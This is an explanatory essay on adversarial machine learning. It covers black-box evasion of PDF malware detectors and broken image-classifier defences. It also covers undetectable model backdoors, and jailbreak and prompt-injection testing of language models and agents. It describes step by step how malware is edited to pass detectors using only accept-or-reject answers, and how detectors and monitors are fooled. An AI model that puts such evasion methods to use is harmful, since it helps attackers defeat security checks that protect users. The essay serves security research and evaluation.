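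The program ran on one desktop computer, which could test about 1,000 variants an hour in the sandbox. At that rate, it could run about 270 tests in 16 minutes and about 80 in 5 minutes. Sandbox testing took most of the time, so an attacker with more machines could go faster.

Evading PDFrate was often trivial. Inserting a single page was enough for 155 of the 500 files, and sequences of at most 45 edits were enough for 400. The remaining 100, most of which had started with very high scores, needed between 48 and 354 edits. Many of the edits were redundant. The 85-edit sequence that evaded Hidost for 198 files changed only 23 features.

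In one example, inserting pages from a legitimate document into a malicious PDF lowered its PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43 and left the exploit intact. The number of pages rose from 1 to 68 and the number of fonts from 0 to 70, and the fonts contributed most to the drop. The resulting file is borderline both because its score is just below the threshold and because some of its features suggest a malicious file while others suggest a legitimate one.

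The assumption that attackers can only add objects was also wrong, though this mattered little because additions alone could also evade Hidost. Of the 2,859 evasive files that the search found for Hidost, 2,077 combined additions with deletions and 761 used only additions, which Hidost's makers had believed it could withstand. Some deletions removed parts that look essential. For example, PDFrate counts a keyword that marks JavaScript, but the targeted reader runs the script without it.

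An attacker with access only to Hidost could have evaded PDFrate with 77.6% of the files, but one with access only to PDFrate could have evaded Hidost with 0.4%. These rates fit the explanation that an attack transfers only if it changes what the other detector measures. Evading Hidost requires changing the tree of objects, which also alters many of PDFrate's counts and positions, while evading PDFrate can leave most of the places Hidost checks unchanged. Judged by transfer rates, Hidost improved on PDFrate, but the improvement disappeared once the attacker could query Hidost itself.

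The 500 files were selected from an archive of 10,980. Only a fraction of the archive showed malicious behaviour in the sandbox. This limits the experiment more than the attack, since a malware author can set up a test environment that suits his own malware. The selection also left out 882 of 1,384 working files because Hidost failed to flag them even without edits designed to evade it.

### Building a progress signal from yes or no

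Xu and colleagues thought hiding the scores might make their search infeasible. An email provider, for instance, typically reveals only whether it has blocked an attachment. If it blocks two variants, the attacker cannot tell which came closer to getting through.

Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, found a way to tell. Their program applies a long series of random edits to a malicious file. At some point the file stops working, and at some point the detector starts to accept it. Let m be the number of edits before the file breaks and r the number before the detector accepts it. The score of the series is

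s = m − r.

If s is positive, the detector accepted a file that still worked, and the search ends. If s is negative, its size measures how far the attempt fell short.

For a typical file, m was 42 and r was 60, which gives a score of −18. Suppose another random series of edits to the same file breaks it after 45 edits and gets it accepted after 52. This series scores −7, so its early edits have probably disguised the file faster than they damaged it. The program therefore tries new random edits from the point three-quarters of the way to the break in the second series. In each round it generates 20 series and keeps the best five.

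The program can find m and r by halving the interval with each test instead of testing after every edit, because random changes hardly ever make a broken file work again and accepted files rarely become suspicious again. If a file works after 32 edits but not after 64, the program next tries 48. For a series of 80 edits, this takes at most seven tests.

The method evaded both detectors with all 500 files that Xu and colleagues had used. Against PDFrate, it needed fewer than 500 accept-or-reject answers for most files and 786 for the hardest. Against Hidost, it took an average of five minutes per file, using ten machines instead of one. Random edits, with a check after each, also succeeded every time but took 6.7 hours per file. On average, about one in 1,000 random series of edits evaded PDFrate, and one in 1,550 evaded Hidost. Working evasions were not especially rare, so the progress signal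 mainly saved time.

Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter by lowering their thresholds, and allowed at most 2,500 queries per file. They compared their method with Xu and colleagues' method, which uses the scores, and with random edits that use the halving trick but no progress signal. The table gives the share of files that each method got past the detector.

| Detector and threshold | Guided by accept or reject | Guided by scores | Random edits |
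|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.45 | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| PDFrate, 0.40 | 67% | 52% | 38% |
| PDFrate, 0.35 | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| Hidost, −0.25 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Hidost, −0.50 | 86% | 72% | 57% |
| Hidost, −0.75 | 62% | 50% | 8% |

The attacker with less information did better. Dang and colleagues suspect this is because their signal also reflects how close a file is to breaking, which the detector's score does not. They add that if a detector can be fooled, its scores are not a reliable guide to how malicious a file is. The comparison somewhat favours their method because they tuned its settings and switched off the other program's reuse of successful edits. The result is still strong evidence that an attacker can succeed without the detector's scores.

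The table also shows that many of the easy evasions score close to the threshold. PDFrate's designers reported that any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gives nearly the same accuracy, because ordinary files score close to 0 or 1. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.35 should therefore have little effect on accuracy, and it blocked about two-thirds of the files that would otherwise have evaded detection. Dang and colleagues recommend further study of stricter thresholds. An attacker who can send more than 2,500 queries would presumably still get some of the blocked files through.

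### Why the attacker need not understand the features

Šrndić and Laskov expected Hidost to be secure because its nonlinear transformation was hard to invert, but none of the later attacks inverted it. Each attack needed a signal of progress, which could be a calculated gradient, a surrogate's score, the detector's own score or a count of edits. Each also needed a test of whether the file still worked, unless the attacker made only edits that could not break it.

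Checking that edited malware still works is much easier for an attacker than detecting malware is for a defender. A detector has to recognise any malicious behaviour in files it has never seen, while an attacker only has to check that his own malware still does what it is supposed to do. He also doesn't have to predict an edit's side effects, because the detector's response already reflects them.

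Complexity could still defeat such a search by making the progress signal useless. Dang and colleagues describe a theoretical case in which this happens. Each edit has some chance of getting the file accepted and some chance of breaking it, and neither chance depends on the earlier edits. An edit that does neither brings the file no closer to either outcome. All the working files that the detector still rejects are then equally promising, so choosing among them is no better than choosing at random.

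In PDFrate, the effect of an edit seems to have depended little on what the attacker had already changed, at least for the files Dang and colleagues examined. When they applied 1,000 random series of five edits to one file, and another 1,000 to an edited version of it, the score changed by similar amounts. When edits behave this way, an attacker can test them one at a time, which takes hundreds of trials instead of a billion. A random forest can represent very complicated interactions among features, but judging from this experiment, PDFrate's forest responded to random edits much more simply.

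The number of features was a poor guide to the effort needed for evasion. Hidost has thirty times as many features as PDFrate, yet Xu and colleagues evaded it three times faster. Dang and colleagues, whose program treated every file separately, found Hidost harder to evade. The results probably differ because a long series of edits that worked against Hidost tended to work for many files. One series of 61 edits succeeded with 334 of the 500 files, and a program that reuses such a series needs to do little further work.

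### Newer detectors

These results are old. The 500 files exploited flaws that became known in 2007 and 2009, and the sandbox ran Acrobat Reader 8.1.1 on Windows XP. The success rates therefore can't be assumed to hold for the antivirus products of 2026, which may combine several kinds of evidence. Academic detectors have changed less. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on malicious PDFs still builds mainly on the features of PDFrate and Hidost.

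Liu and colleagues' own detector uses much more complex features. It translates every object in a PDF into text resembling low-level program code, and a language model converts each text into a list of numbers. A neural network then combines these lists, following the references between objects. They report that the detector stopped all of the strongest realistic attacks they tried, with false alarms on only 0.07% of legitimate files. Its accuracy was 99.93% on their main set of files and 96.62% on a broader one.

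Liu and colleagues expect graphs of this kind to resist evasion because behaviour is difficult to disguise within them. That is plausible, but the makers of Hidost had a similar intuition about their nonlinear transformation. Much depends on whether the attacks used to test a defence were adaptive, that is, designed with that defence in mind. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) draws this distinction for systems that add a second detector to catch adversarial inputs. An oblivious attack is designed to evade only the malware detector, while an adaptive one is designed to evade both. An adaptive test of the new PDF detector would edit objects and their references, using the detector's output to decide which edits to keep.

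## Why the defender cannot read off the true security level

The success of Liu and colleagues' PDF detector depends on the attacks they tried as much as on the detector. Testing gives only measured robustness, not the true security level S, the share of malicious inputs for which no permitted change works. Let T be the set of attacks that somebody has tried, and let a(x) be the input that attack a makes from a malicious input x. Measured robustness is then

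R = Pr[ g(φ(a(x))) ≥ t for every a in T ].

Each a(x) belongs to A(x), the set of all inputs the attacker could make from x. A classifier that flags everything in A(x) therefore also flags whatever the attacks produce, so

S ≤ R.

Adding an attack can lower R but never raise it. R equals S only if the attacks together find an evasion for every input that has one. The inequality also assumes that the attacks produce real inputs, not just feature lists that may match no file.

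Defenders can widen the gap by the way they combine their results. Suppose one attack gets 40 of 100 malicious files past a detector, and a second gets a different 40 past it. A defender who reports only the best attack's result will put robustness at 60%. A real attacker would try both on each file and use whichever worked, so R is 20%. For this reason, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend counting the best attack on each input.

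### What a failed attack is worth

Call a classifier sound if no evasion exists within the stated threat model. When an attack fails, either the classifier is sound or the attack was too poor to find the hole. How far the failure should raise a defender's confidence depends on how likely the attack was to find a hole if there was one. If p is the probability of soundness before the test and d is the chance that the attack finds an existing hole, Bayes' rule gives

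P(sound | attack failed) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Suppose a defender expects from experience that 30 of every 100 new classifiers are sound. If the classifiers are simple, an attack might find holes in 90% of the unsound ones, breaking 63 of the 70. Of the 37 that survive, 30 are sound, so the defender can be 81% confident in a simple classifier that survives. If the classifiers are complex and the same attack finds holes in only 30% of the unsound ones, it breaks 21. Of the 79 that survive, 30 are sound, so the defender's confidence in a survivor rises only from 30% to 38%.

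Complexity may also make a classifier more likely to be sound in the first place. But the complex classifiers would have to start with a 75% probability of being sound, instead of 30%, to reach 81% after the same failed attack, and a defender who starts there has already assumed most of what the test was meant to find out.

Running more attacks helps if they fail independently. If seven independent attacks all failed, and each had a 30% chance of finding an existing hole, confidence in the complex classifier would rise to 84%. But attacks often fail for a shared reason. If all seven follow the gradient and the classifier has no useful gradient, the last six failures add almost no evidence beyond the first. The defender also rarely knows d, the chance that an attack finds an existing hole, and the published record suggests that researchers have often overestimated it.

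### Defences that hid the gradient

Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient, so anything that degrades the gradient makes the network look robust. The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 had degraded gradients by accident, and by 2018 such gradients were common in published defences.

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but offered no proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which arise in three ways:

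- Three of the seven defences had shattered gradients. They included a step, such as rounding, that has no gradient or gives a wrong one.
- Two had stochastic gradients. They made random changes to the input or the network, so a gradient calculated for one random draw was misleading for the next.
- Two had vanishing or exploding gradients. They put the input through a very long calculation, and the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control on the way. If each of 50 steps halves it, less than a thousandth of a trillionth remains.

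Athalye and colleagues broke six of these defences completely and one partly, each under the limits its designers had set. The table compares some of the original claims with the results of the new attacks.

| Defence | What it does to an image | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
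| Input transformations | Rebuilds the image, for example from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Redraws the image to resemble the training data | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding resembles defending with more features. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, so each measurement turns into ten. A small change to the pixel usually leaves all ten digits unchanged, so the gradient disappears. The new attack used the real encoding to calculate the network's output, but calculated the gradient as if each digit rose smoothly from 0 to 1. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to an evasion.

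The attack on PixelDefend used a similar approximation. The redrawn image looks almost like the original, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the redrawing had not happened. Against random resizing, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. The defence's designers had called an attack over so many possibilities "computationally impossible".

The two defences that did not hide their gradients were both based on adversarial training, and the new attacks did not refute their comparatively modest claims. Under attack, one network kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% under a tighter limit on changes to the image. Combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training had appeared to do far better, at 80%, but accuracy fell to 30% against the new attack, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The combined network had trained on examples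 from a weak attack and learned to resist little else, so adding thermometer encoding made it less robust even though its measured robustness rose.

A defender can check for a poor attack by running tests whose outcome is known in advance. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always evade the defence, because he can replace the image with a different one. An attack that still fails is missing evasions that certainly exist. Athalye and colleagues list this among several warning signs. An attack should also succeed more often when it may make larger changes, many small steps should work at least as well as one, and random guessing should not find evasions that the gradient search misses.

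An attacker with full access should also do at least as well as one without it. The designers' original tests of thermometer encoding failed this check, which was evidence that their full-access attack was poor. Inputs built to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access reduced it only to 80%. Athalye and colleagues caution that their list of checks may not cover every case, so an attack that passes them all may still be poor.

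### Adaptive tests that were still too weak

Researchers quickly learned to test each defence with an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers including such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then re-examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

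Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so they were not a random sample. But they reported every defence they initially selected, and none withstood attack. In twelve cases the designers acknowledged that the attack worked, and in the other they did not reply. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces the same cycle back to 2017, when Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial inputs.

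One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, hides the gradient on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest values, a tenth of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values are kept, so the network's score changes abruptly. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when the defence was combined with adversarial training. Their tests included attacks of only 20 to 40 steps and inputs built to fool a separately trained copy of the network.

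Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random variations of each image. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, so this defence too had made adversarial training worse. They also point out that even the best attacks that use a separate copy usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less, however wrong it is.

Another defence looks for adversarial images by adding random noise and checking whether the network's scores shift suspiciously. Standard attacks produce images that are either unusually close to the threshold or classified with unusual confidence, and both kinds react oddly to noise. The designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues altered each attacked image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of them.

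A more elaborate version of the detector, which used ten sources of noise and thousands of extra calculations per image, caught only 10% of the altered images. Ten checks produce more false alarms than one, so each check has to be more lenient to keep the false alarm rate the same. When Tramèr and colleagues also made the altered images resistant to noise, the detection rate was 0%, below the false alarm rate on ordinary images.

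The most complicated defence that Tramèr and colleagues describe in detail uses three neural networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a separate detection step. Standard attacks could not reduce its accuracy to zero even with unreasonably large changes to the images, which is a warning sign that the attacks were poor. When Tramèr and colleagues tried adding random noise a few thousand times, accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 50%.

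The attacker did not need to add noise. The classifier's random sampling made it misclassify even unmodified images 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly. If each submission has an independent 5% chance of error, 14 submissions give a better than even chance of at least one misclassification. Drawing more random samples would fix this but slow down classification. The original evaluation missed this weakness because it used more sophisticated attacks.

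In a fourth case, the network's last step took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm of the result. These operations cancel out mathematically, but computing them made the gradient unstable. The step did not affect the classifier's decisions, and removing it was enough to break the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a complex defence can fall to a simple attack, because such a defence often depends on only one or two of its parts. Someone still has to find out which parts. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so they argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In the notation of the example with 100 classifiers, complexity had lowered d far more than it had raised p.

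### Clean code and research code

Researchers have since tested whether this work can be automated using AI agents, programs in which a language model plans its own steps and writes and runs code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of published defences for image classifiers and asked them to produce adversarial images. Some of the defences were in their original research code, while others had been rewritten for a teaching course to be as easy to analyse as possible. The table shows the share of defences that the agents broke.

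| Attacker | Rewritten for clarity | Original research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

In the preprint, Carlini and colleagues list 24 rewritten defences and 51 original implementations. They count a defence as broken if the attack cuts accuracy to less than half of its normal value. The two groups do not contain exactly the same defences, which may explain some of the gap. The models may also have seen the teaching course in training, since it is public. But judging from the agents' own records, the code itself seems to have been a large part of the difficulty.

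The preprint breaks the attack into four stages and counts how many of the 51 original implementations the best agent of the time, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, got through each. The agent turned 31 of them into a function that takes an image and returns the probability of each class, and obtained gradients for 22. A single step along the gradient succeeded against 13, and a full attack against 11. Half of the agent's 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had a working function to attack. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, but this was because they kept calling functions that the old version did not have, which doesn't make the classifiers any more robust.

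Human researchers had the same trouble. While assembling the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with published code, but could reproduce only 46 after a few hours' work on each. Outdated libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures. An outside researcher who wanted to check the robustness claimed in the other 165 papers might have had to repair the software first.

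Having to understand the code may deter many real attackers, but only until somebody works out how the defence fails. Anyone can then reuse the method. Athalye and colleagues also reject the claim that a slower attack means a more robust defence. They say a classifier is no safer if finding an evasion takes ten seconds instead of one.

An attacker may not need the code. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks can break many of these defences without calculating a gradient, and the attacks on PDFrate and Hidost needed only accept-or-reject answers. Untidy code slows the defender's own testers, who need to know which part of the classifier stops attacks, without slowing such an attacker.

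Any protection from messy code is also shrinking. Between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4, success on the original code more than doubled, while success on the rewritten defences rose by only four percentage points. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so the 37% is better read as a minimum for agents in late 2026 than as an estimate of their ability.

### Why proof is expensive

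A defender who could prove that no evasion exists would not need to interpret failed attacks. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) studies such proofs for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. If we specify which ReLUs leave their input unchanged and which output 0, the whole network reduces to weighted sums. Standard software can then quickly establish whether an evasion with that pattern exists, at least if the permitted changes are defined by simple limits on each measurement.

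The difficulty is the number of patterns, which can reach 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, in a network with 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input meets given conditions on a network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. As with the search for evasions, this is a worst-case result, so some methods may still work on many actual networks. Their own program verified properties of networks of about this size, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, but modern image classifiers have far more units.

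Worst-case hardness hinders the defender more than the attacker. An attacker needs only one pattern that contains an evasion, and anyone can check the evasion by running the classifier on it. The defender has to rule out every pattern, and no general method is known for making the proof short. Even a proof that covers 99% of the patterns leaves open whether the remaining 1% contain an evasion.

Malicious files pose a further problem because a proof needs an exact description of what the attacker may do. It is easy to state a limit on how much each pixel may change, but hard to define the set of PDF files that still exploit a particular flaw and look plausible to the recipient. Some classifiers are designed to make proofs easier, but their guarantees can be narrow. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that one popular method's guarantee typically covers only changes even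 smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

### Weaknesses that testing cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) show that a dishonest supplier can hide a weakness that no practical test will reveal. Their simplest construction uses digital signatures, like Garg and colleagues' defence, but here the supplier holds the secret key. The supplier trains an ordinary classifier and adds a check for whether certain details of the input encode a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the classifier gives whatever verdict the supplier wants. Otherwise it behaves normally.

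The supplier can disguise any input by making small changes that encode a signature. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the hidden behaviour. In the example with 100 classifiers, d is then practically zero, and confidence in the classifier stays at 30% however many attacks fail.

A tester who can read the program might notice the signature check. But for certain learning methods that use randomly chosen features, Goldwasser and colleagues construct a backdoor that even someone with all the weights and training data cannot detect. The supplier only has to tamper with the random choices, and the proof relies on a different cryptographic assumption. Such a classifier can look exactly like a robust one even though nearly every input has an adversarial version nearby.

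These results require a supplier who deliberately hides the weakness. They give no reason to think that ordinary training produces weaknesses that are equally hard to find, and known methods could usually find those in the published defences. But the results rule out a general test that could certify a classifier from outside, whoever built it. A company that buys a malware detector from a supplier it does not trust cannot make up for the lack of trust with more testing.

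### Language models

For an image classifier, S is at least well defined. Researchers can agree that the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range and that an attack succeeds if the label is wrong. A language model that decides whether to answer or refuse a request is also a kind of classifier, but its developers cannot define the permitted attacks or success as precisely. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that this makes the security of language models harder to define, achieve and measure than that of earlier classifiers.

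Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Almost any text counts as a permitted input, so A(x) has no useful boundary. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, and non-experts find it hard to judge whether dangerous-looking instructions would actually work. If researchers disagree about which answers are harmful, they will disagree about S even when they have seen the same tests.

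Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues report that many such tests count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. A test can also miss successful attacks when the defence resembles the judge. Suppose the judge detects 90% of harmful answers, and the defence is a filter that blocks exactly those. The measured success rate will be zero, even though a tenth of the harmful answers still reach the user.

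The search for attacks on language models is also less systematic than for image models, where automated gradient-based methods reliably beat people. Text can't be changed in small steps, and people still find better attacks than automated search does, for example by spreading a request over several turns of conversation. Measured robustness therefore depends partly on who did the testing and for how long. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so a result may no longer apply a month later.

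Rando and colleagues consider the objection that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but think that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved.

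They also discuss using several layers of safeguards, some of them secret, to make failures rarer. They grant that this has clearly protected users, but warn that it prevents rigorous adaptive testing, so developers may gain apparent safety but understand less about how secure their systems are. Similarly, a complex malware detector may stop more attacks while making its remaining weaknesses harder to find.

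When the aim is scientific understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrower problems with formal definitions. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn et al., 2025) makes a similar case. However, security against a narrow set of attacks may be poor evidence of security against the attacks people actually use. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that researchers who cannot solve the narrow problems will do better with the vague ones.

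Defences for language models have begun to fail as image defences did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined twelve published defences and found that stronger adaptive attacks could get past them.

Success is easier to define for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email, because the model either carries out the hidden instruction or does not. The measured success rate still depends heavily on how persistent the attacker is. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark from 2026, has AI attackers try to manipulate AI agents in 21 scenarios. Counting only the first attempt, 0–1% of the attacks succeeded, but the rate rose to between 8.3% and 19.0% against the same agents when the attacker could read their responses and adapt over 15 rounds.

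Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) shows the same dependence. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and the success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%. A buyer who compared the 3.1% with the 2.0% might think the models similar, but within 15 attempts their rates differ by a factor of ten.

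If each attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, about 38% of attacks would succeed within 15 attempts. The actual rate of 20.0% suggests that attempts tend to fail together, so 15 failures are weaker evidence of security than 15 independent failures would be. A different attacker may still succeed where all of those attempts failed. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three AI attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone, so a defender who tested with only that attacker could have missed more than half of them.

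## What the attacker does not know, and how far that protects

An attacker rarely knows a classifier's true security level any better than the defender does. He doesn't need to, because he needs only one harmful file that evades the classifier and still works, while the defender has to rule out every such file.

Before that first success, the attacker often has to guess which features affect the verdict and how close his last attempt came to the threshold. Even after a success, he can't be sure whether anyone will notice it later. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every layer of security at five companies over ten months, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*. They had these messages because the recipients recognised them as phishing and reported them.

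Uncertainty can also make an attacker give up too soon. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that no evasion exists and that one random attempt in 1,000 would succeed. After 1,000 failures, he should still think there is a 27% chance that evasion is possible. If he stops there, he may be abandoning an easy target. The assumed success rate is realistic, since about one in 1,000 of Dang and colleagues' random series of edits evaded PDFrate. But this uncertainty protects a weak classifier only as long as every attacker gives up.

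Failed attempts may also lose the attacker an account or expose his whole campaign. If each failure has an independent 1 in 200 chance of exposing the campaign, an attacker who fails ten times has a 95% chance of staying hidden, while one who fails 500 times has an 8% chance. Features that lengthen the search therefore protect much better when someone is watching for failures. One of the three industry case studies in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is Facebook's spam detector, whose first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, such as those that rely on many queries. An attacker with a good surrogate avoids most of this risk because he can fail in private.

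### Ten yes/no features

A classifier that is hard to evade may still be a poor choice if the defender also has to notice evasions and recover from them. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument with a toy problem. Inputs have N yes/no features, and the training data consists of one legitimate example with all the features and one malicious example with none. Any single feature separates the two, so the designer can choose among many rules. The table covers five of these rules for N = 10, against an attacker who submits random combinations of features.

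| The classifier accepts an input if it has | Share of random probes accepted | Chance that an accepted probe is identical to the legitimate example |
|---|---|---|
| one particular feature | 512 in 1,024 | 1 in 512 |
| all ten features | 1 in 1,024 | certain |
| at least one feature | 1,023 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,023 |
| more than half of the features | 386 in 1,024 | 1 in 386 |
| all of five features, chosen at random each time | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32 |

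Sethi and colleagues give the share of combinations that satisfy the majority rule as one half. That is right for an odd number of features, but with ten features, 252 of the 1,024 combinations split five to five, so only 386 satisfy a strict majority rule.

The last column matters for recovery. If the classifier checks one feature and an attacker gets through with that feature and four others, the defender can retrain on the five the attacker missed. If the attacker's input has all ten features, its feature list matches the legitimate example's, and the defender has to find new features and collect new training data. Sethi and colleagues call this data nullification. Requiring all ten features stops 99.9% of random probes, but any probe that passes causes data nullification.

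The two shares in each row always multiply to 1 in 1,024, which is the chance that a random probe copies the legitimate example, whatever the rule. A strict rule therefore leaves the number of perfect copies unchanged but rejects the imperfect ones, which would have satisfied the attacker and left the defender a way to recover. It also forces the attacker to submit about 1,000 probes, any of which might give him away. The toy problem ignores this advantage to the defender.

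The problem also doesn't require that an accepted input be harmful. If real attacks would stop working when one of the ten features is present, the strict rule would block them all, and the defender would have nothing to recover from.

How well the majority rule protects depends on what the attacker wants. If he starts from the malicious example, he has to change six features to get it past the rule, compared with one under the one-feature rule. If he will take any combination that passes, spreading the decision over ten features hardly slows him down, because his chance per random probe is 38% instead of 50%.

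### Tight and loose classifiers

Sethi and colleagues then tested the argument on small datasets. One was artificial, and the others covered phishing websites, mouse movements made by people and by bots, and two pairs of handwritten digits. Each had 500 to 11,055 records and at most 46 features, far fewer features than Hidost uses.

The simulated attacker learns only whether the classifier accepts each feature list. He submits probes, keeps the ones that pass, and generates further attacks from them. Since he sets feature values directly, the experiments don't show that a real website or mouse movement could have those values.

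To estimate how easily a defender could notice the successful attacks, Sethi and colleagues trained 50 linear classifiers, each on a random half of the features. They counted an attack as borderline if between 25% and 75% of these classifiers voted "legitimate". An input that copies only some features of legitimate data tends to split the vote, so the defender could watch for an increase in split votes. The share of borderline attacks is a proxy and does not measure how many attacks a working monitor would detect, which would also depend on how often legitimate inputs split the vote.

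They compared a one-class model, which learns a tight boundary around legitimate data, with an ordinary two-class model trained on legitimate and malicious examples. The last column of the table combines their figures to show how many attacks would remain if the defender caught every borderline attack.

| Dataset | Model | Attacks accepted | Borderline share of accepted attacks | Accepted and not borderline |
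|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | One-class | 56% | 0% | 56% |
| | Two-class | 89% | 85% | 13% |
| Artificial, 10 features | One-class | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| | Two-class | 99% | 28% | 71% |
| Mouse movements | One-class | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| | Two-class | 99% | 14% | 85% |

The tight model was harder to evade on all three datasets, but none of the attacks that succeeded against it were borderline. Sethi and colleagues conclude that such models can be a bad long-term strategy. The last column supports this for the artificial data with two features. But with ten features, the two-class model would let through far more attacks even with perfect monitoring, and on mouse movements the two models would be about equal. A defender might well prefer to stop 96% of attacks, even if the rest are hard to notice.

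One-class models were too inaccurate on the phishing and digit data to be worth testing. A boundary drawn tightly around legitimate examples can also reject many new legitimate inputs, which limits how often a defender can use one.

### Attackers who avoid borderline regions

The attacker can also use split votes to judge his own inputs. In the next experiment, he trains 50 linear classifiers on his probes and the defender's answers to them. He discards every probe on which fewer than 90% of his classifiers agree, and generates attacks only from the rest. He does this on his own computer, so the defender sees no extra queries.

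The defender here used an ensemble of 50 linear classifiers, a design meant to spread weight over many features. Against attackers who would accept any success, it did no better than a single linear classifier, and the attacks' success rates differed by about one percentage point on average. Filtering raised the attacks' success rate from 93–99.6% to 99.9%. It also cut the share of borderline cases by 38 percentage points on average, and to 1% or less on the artificial and mouse data.

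An attacker can thus learn to avoid the regions where a defender would look for him. He learns about some of the features from each accepted probe, and uses his own classifiers to combine this information into an approximation of what legitimate inputs look like. The more features affect the verdict, the more of them he can learn about this way.

### Randomised verdicts

A defender might try to make a classifier's answers less informative, because copying the classifier is otherwise easy in theory. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if the defender could learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker who sees enough of its answers can efficiently learn an almost exact copy. Training the copy is easier than training the original, because at least one classifier of the right type fits all the answers perfectly. The copy can still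 differ from the original on some inputs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that every attack built on it will work.

Suppose the defender instead trains two classifiers and chooses between them at random for each input, using one of them with probability p. If they disagree on a share Δ of inputs, the attacker's best copy will still be wrong about a share

Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

of the verdicts. An even choice between classifiers that disagree on 10% of inputs gives him an error of 5%. But two accurate classifiers can't disagree often. If each is wrong 2% of the time, they disagree on at most 4% of inputs, and the attacker's error is at most 2%. In experiments with emails from the Enron company, randomising made copying less accurate, but the benefit faded when the defender had more training data and the two classifiers became more alike.

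Vorobeychik and Li find that when an attacker needs a particular input to pass, the defender should choose between two classifiers at random with equal probability, even if one is more accurate. In their model, the attacker tailors the input to one classifier, and it passes with probability 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 4% of inputs, that probability is 98%. The model assumes that an input built to fool one classifier will fool the other as often as the two agree on ordinary inputs, which may not be true. If the attacker can find an input that fools both, randomising doesn't help. Against indiscriminate attacks, such as most spam, the defender should usually use only the more accurate classifier. Vorobeychik and Li worked out these strategies only for two classifiers.

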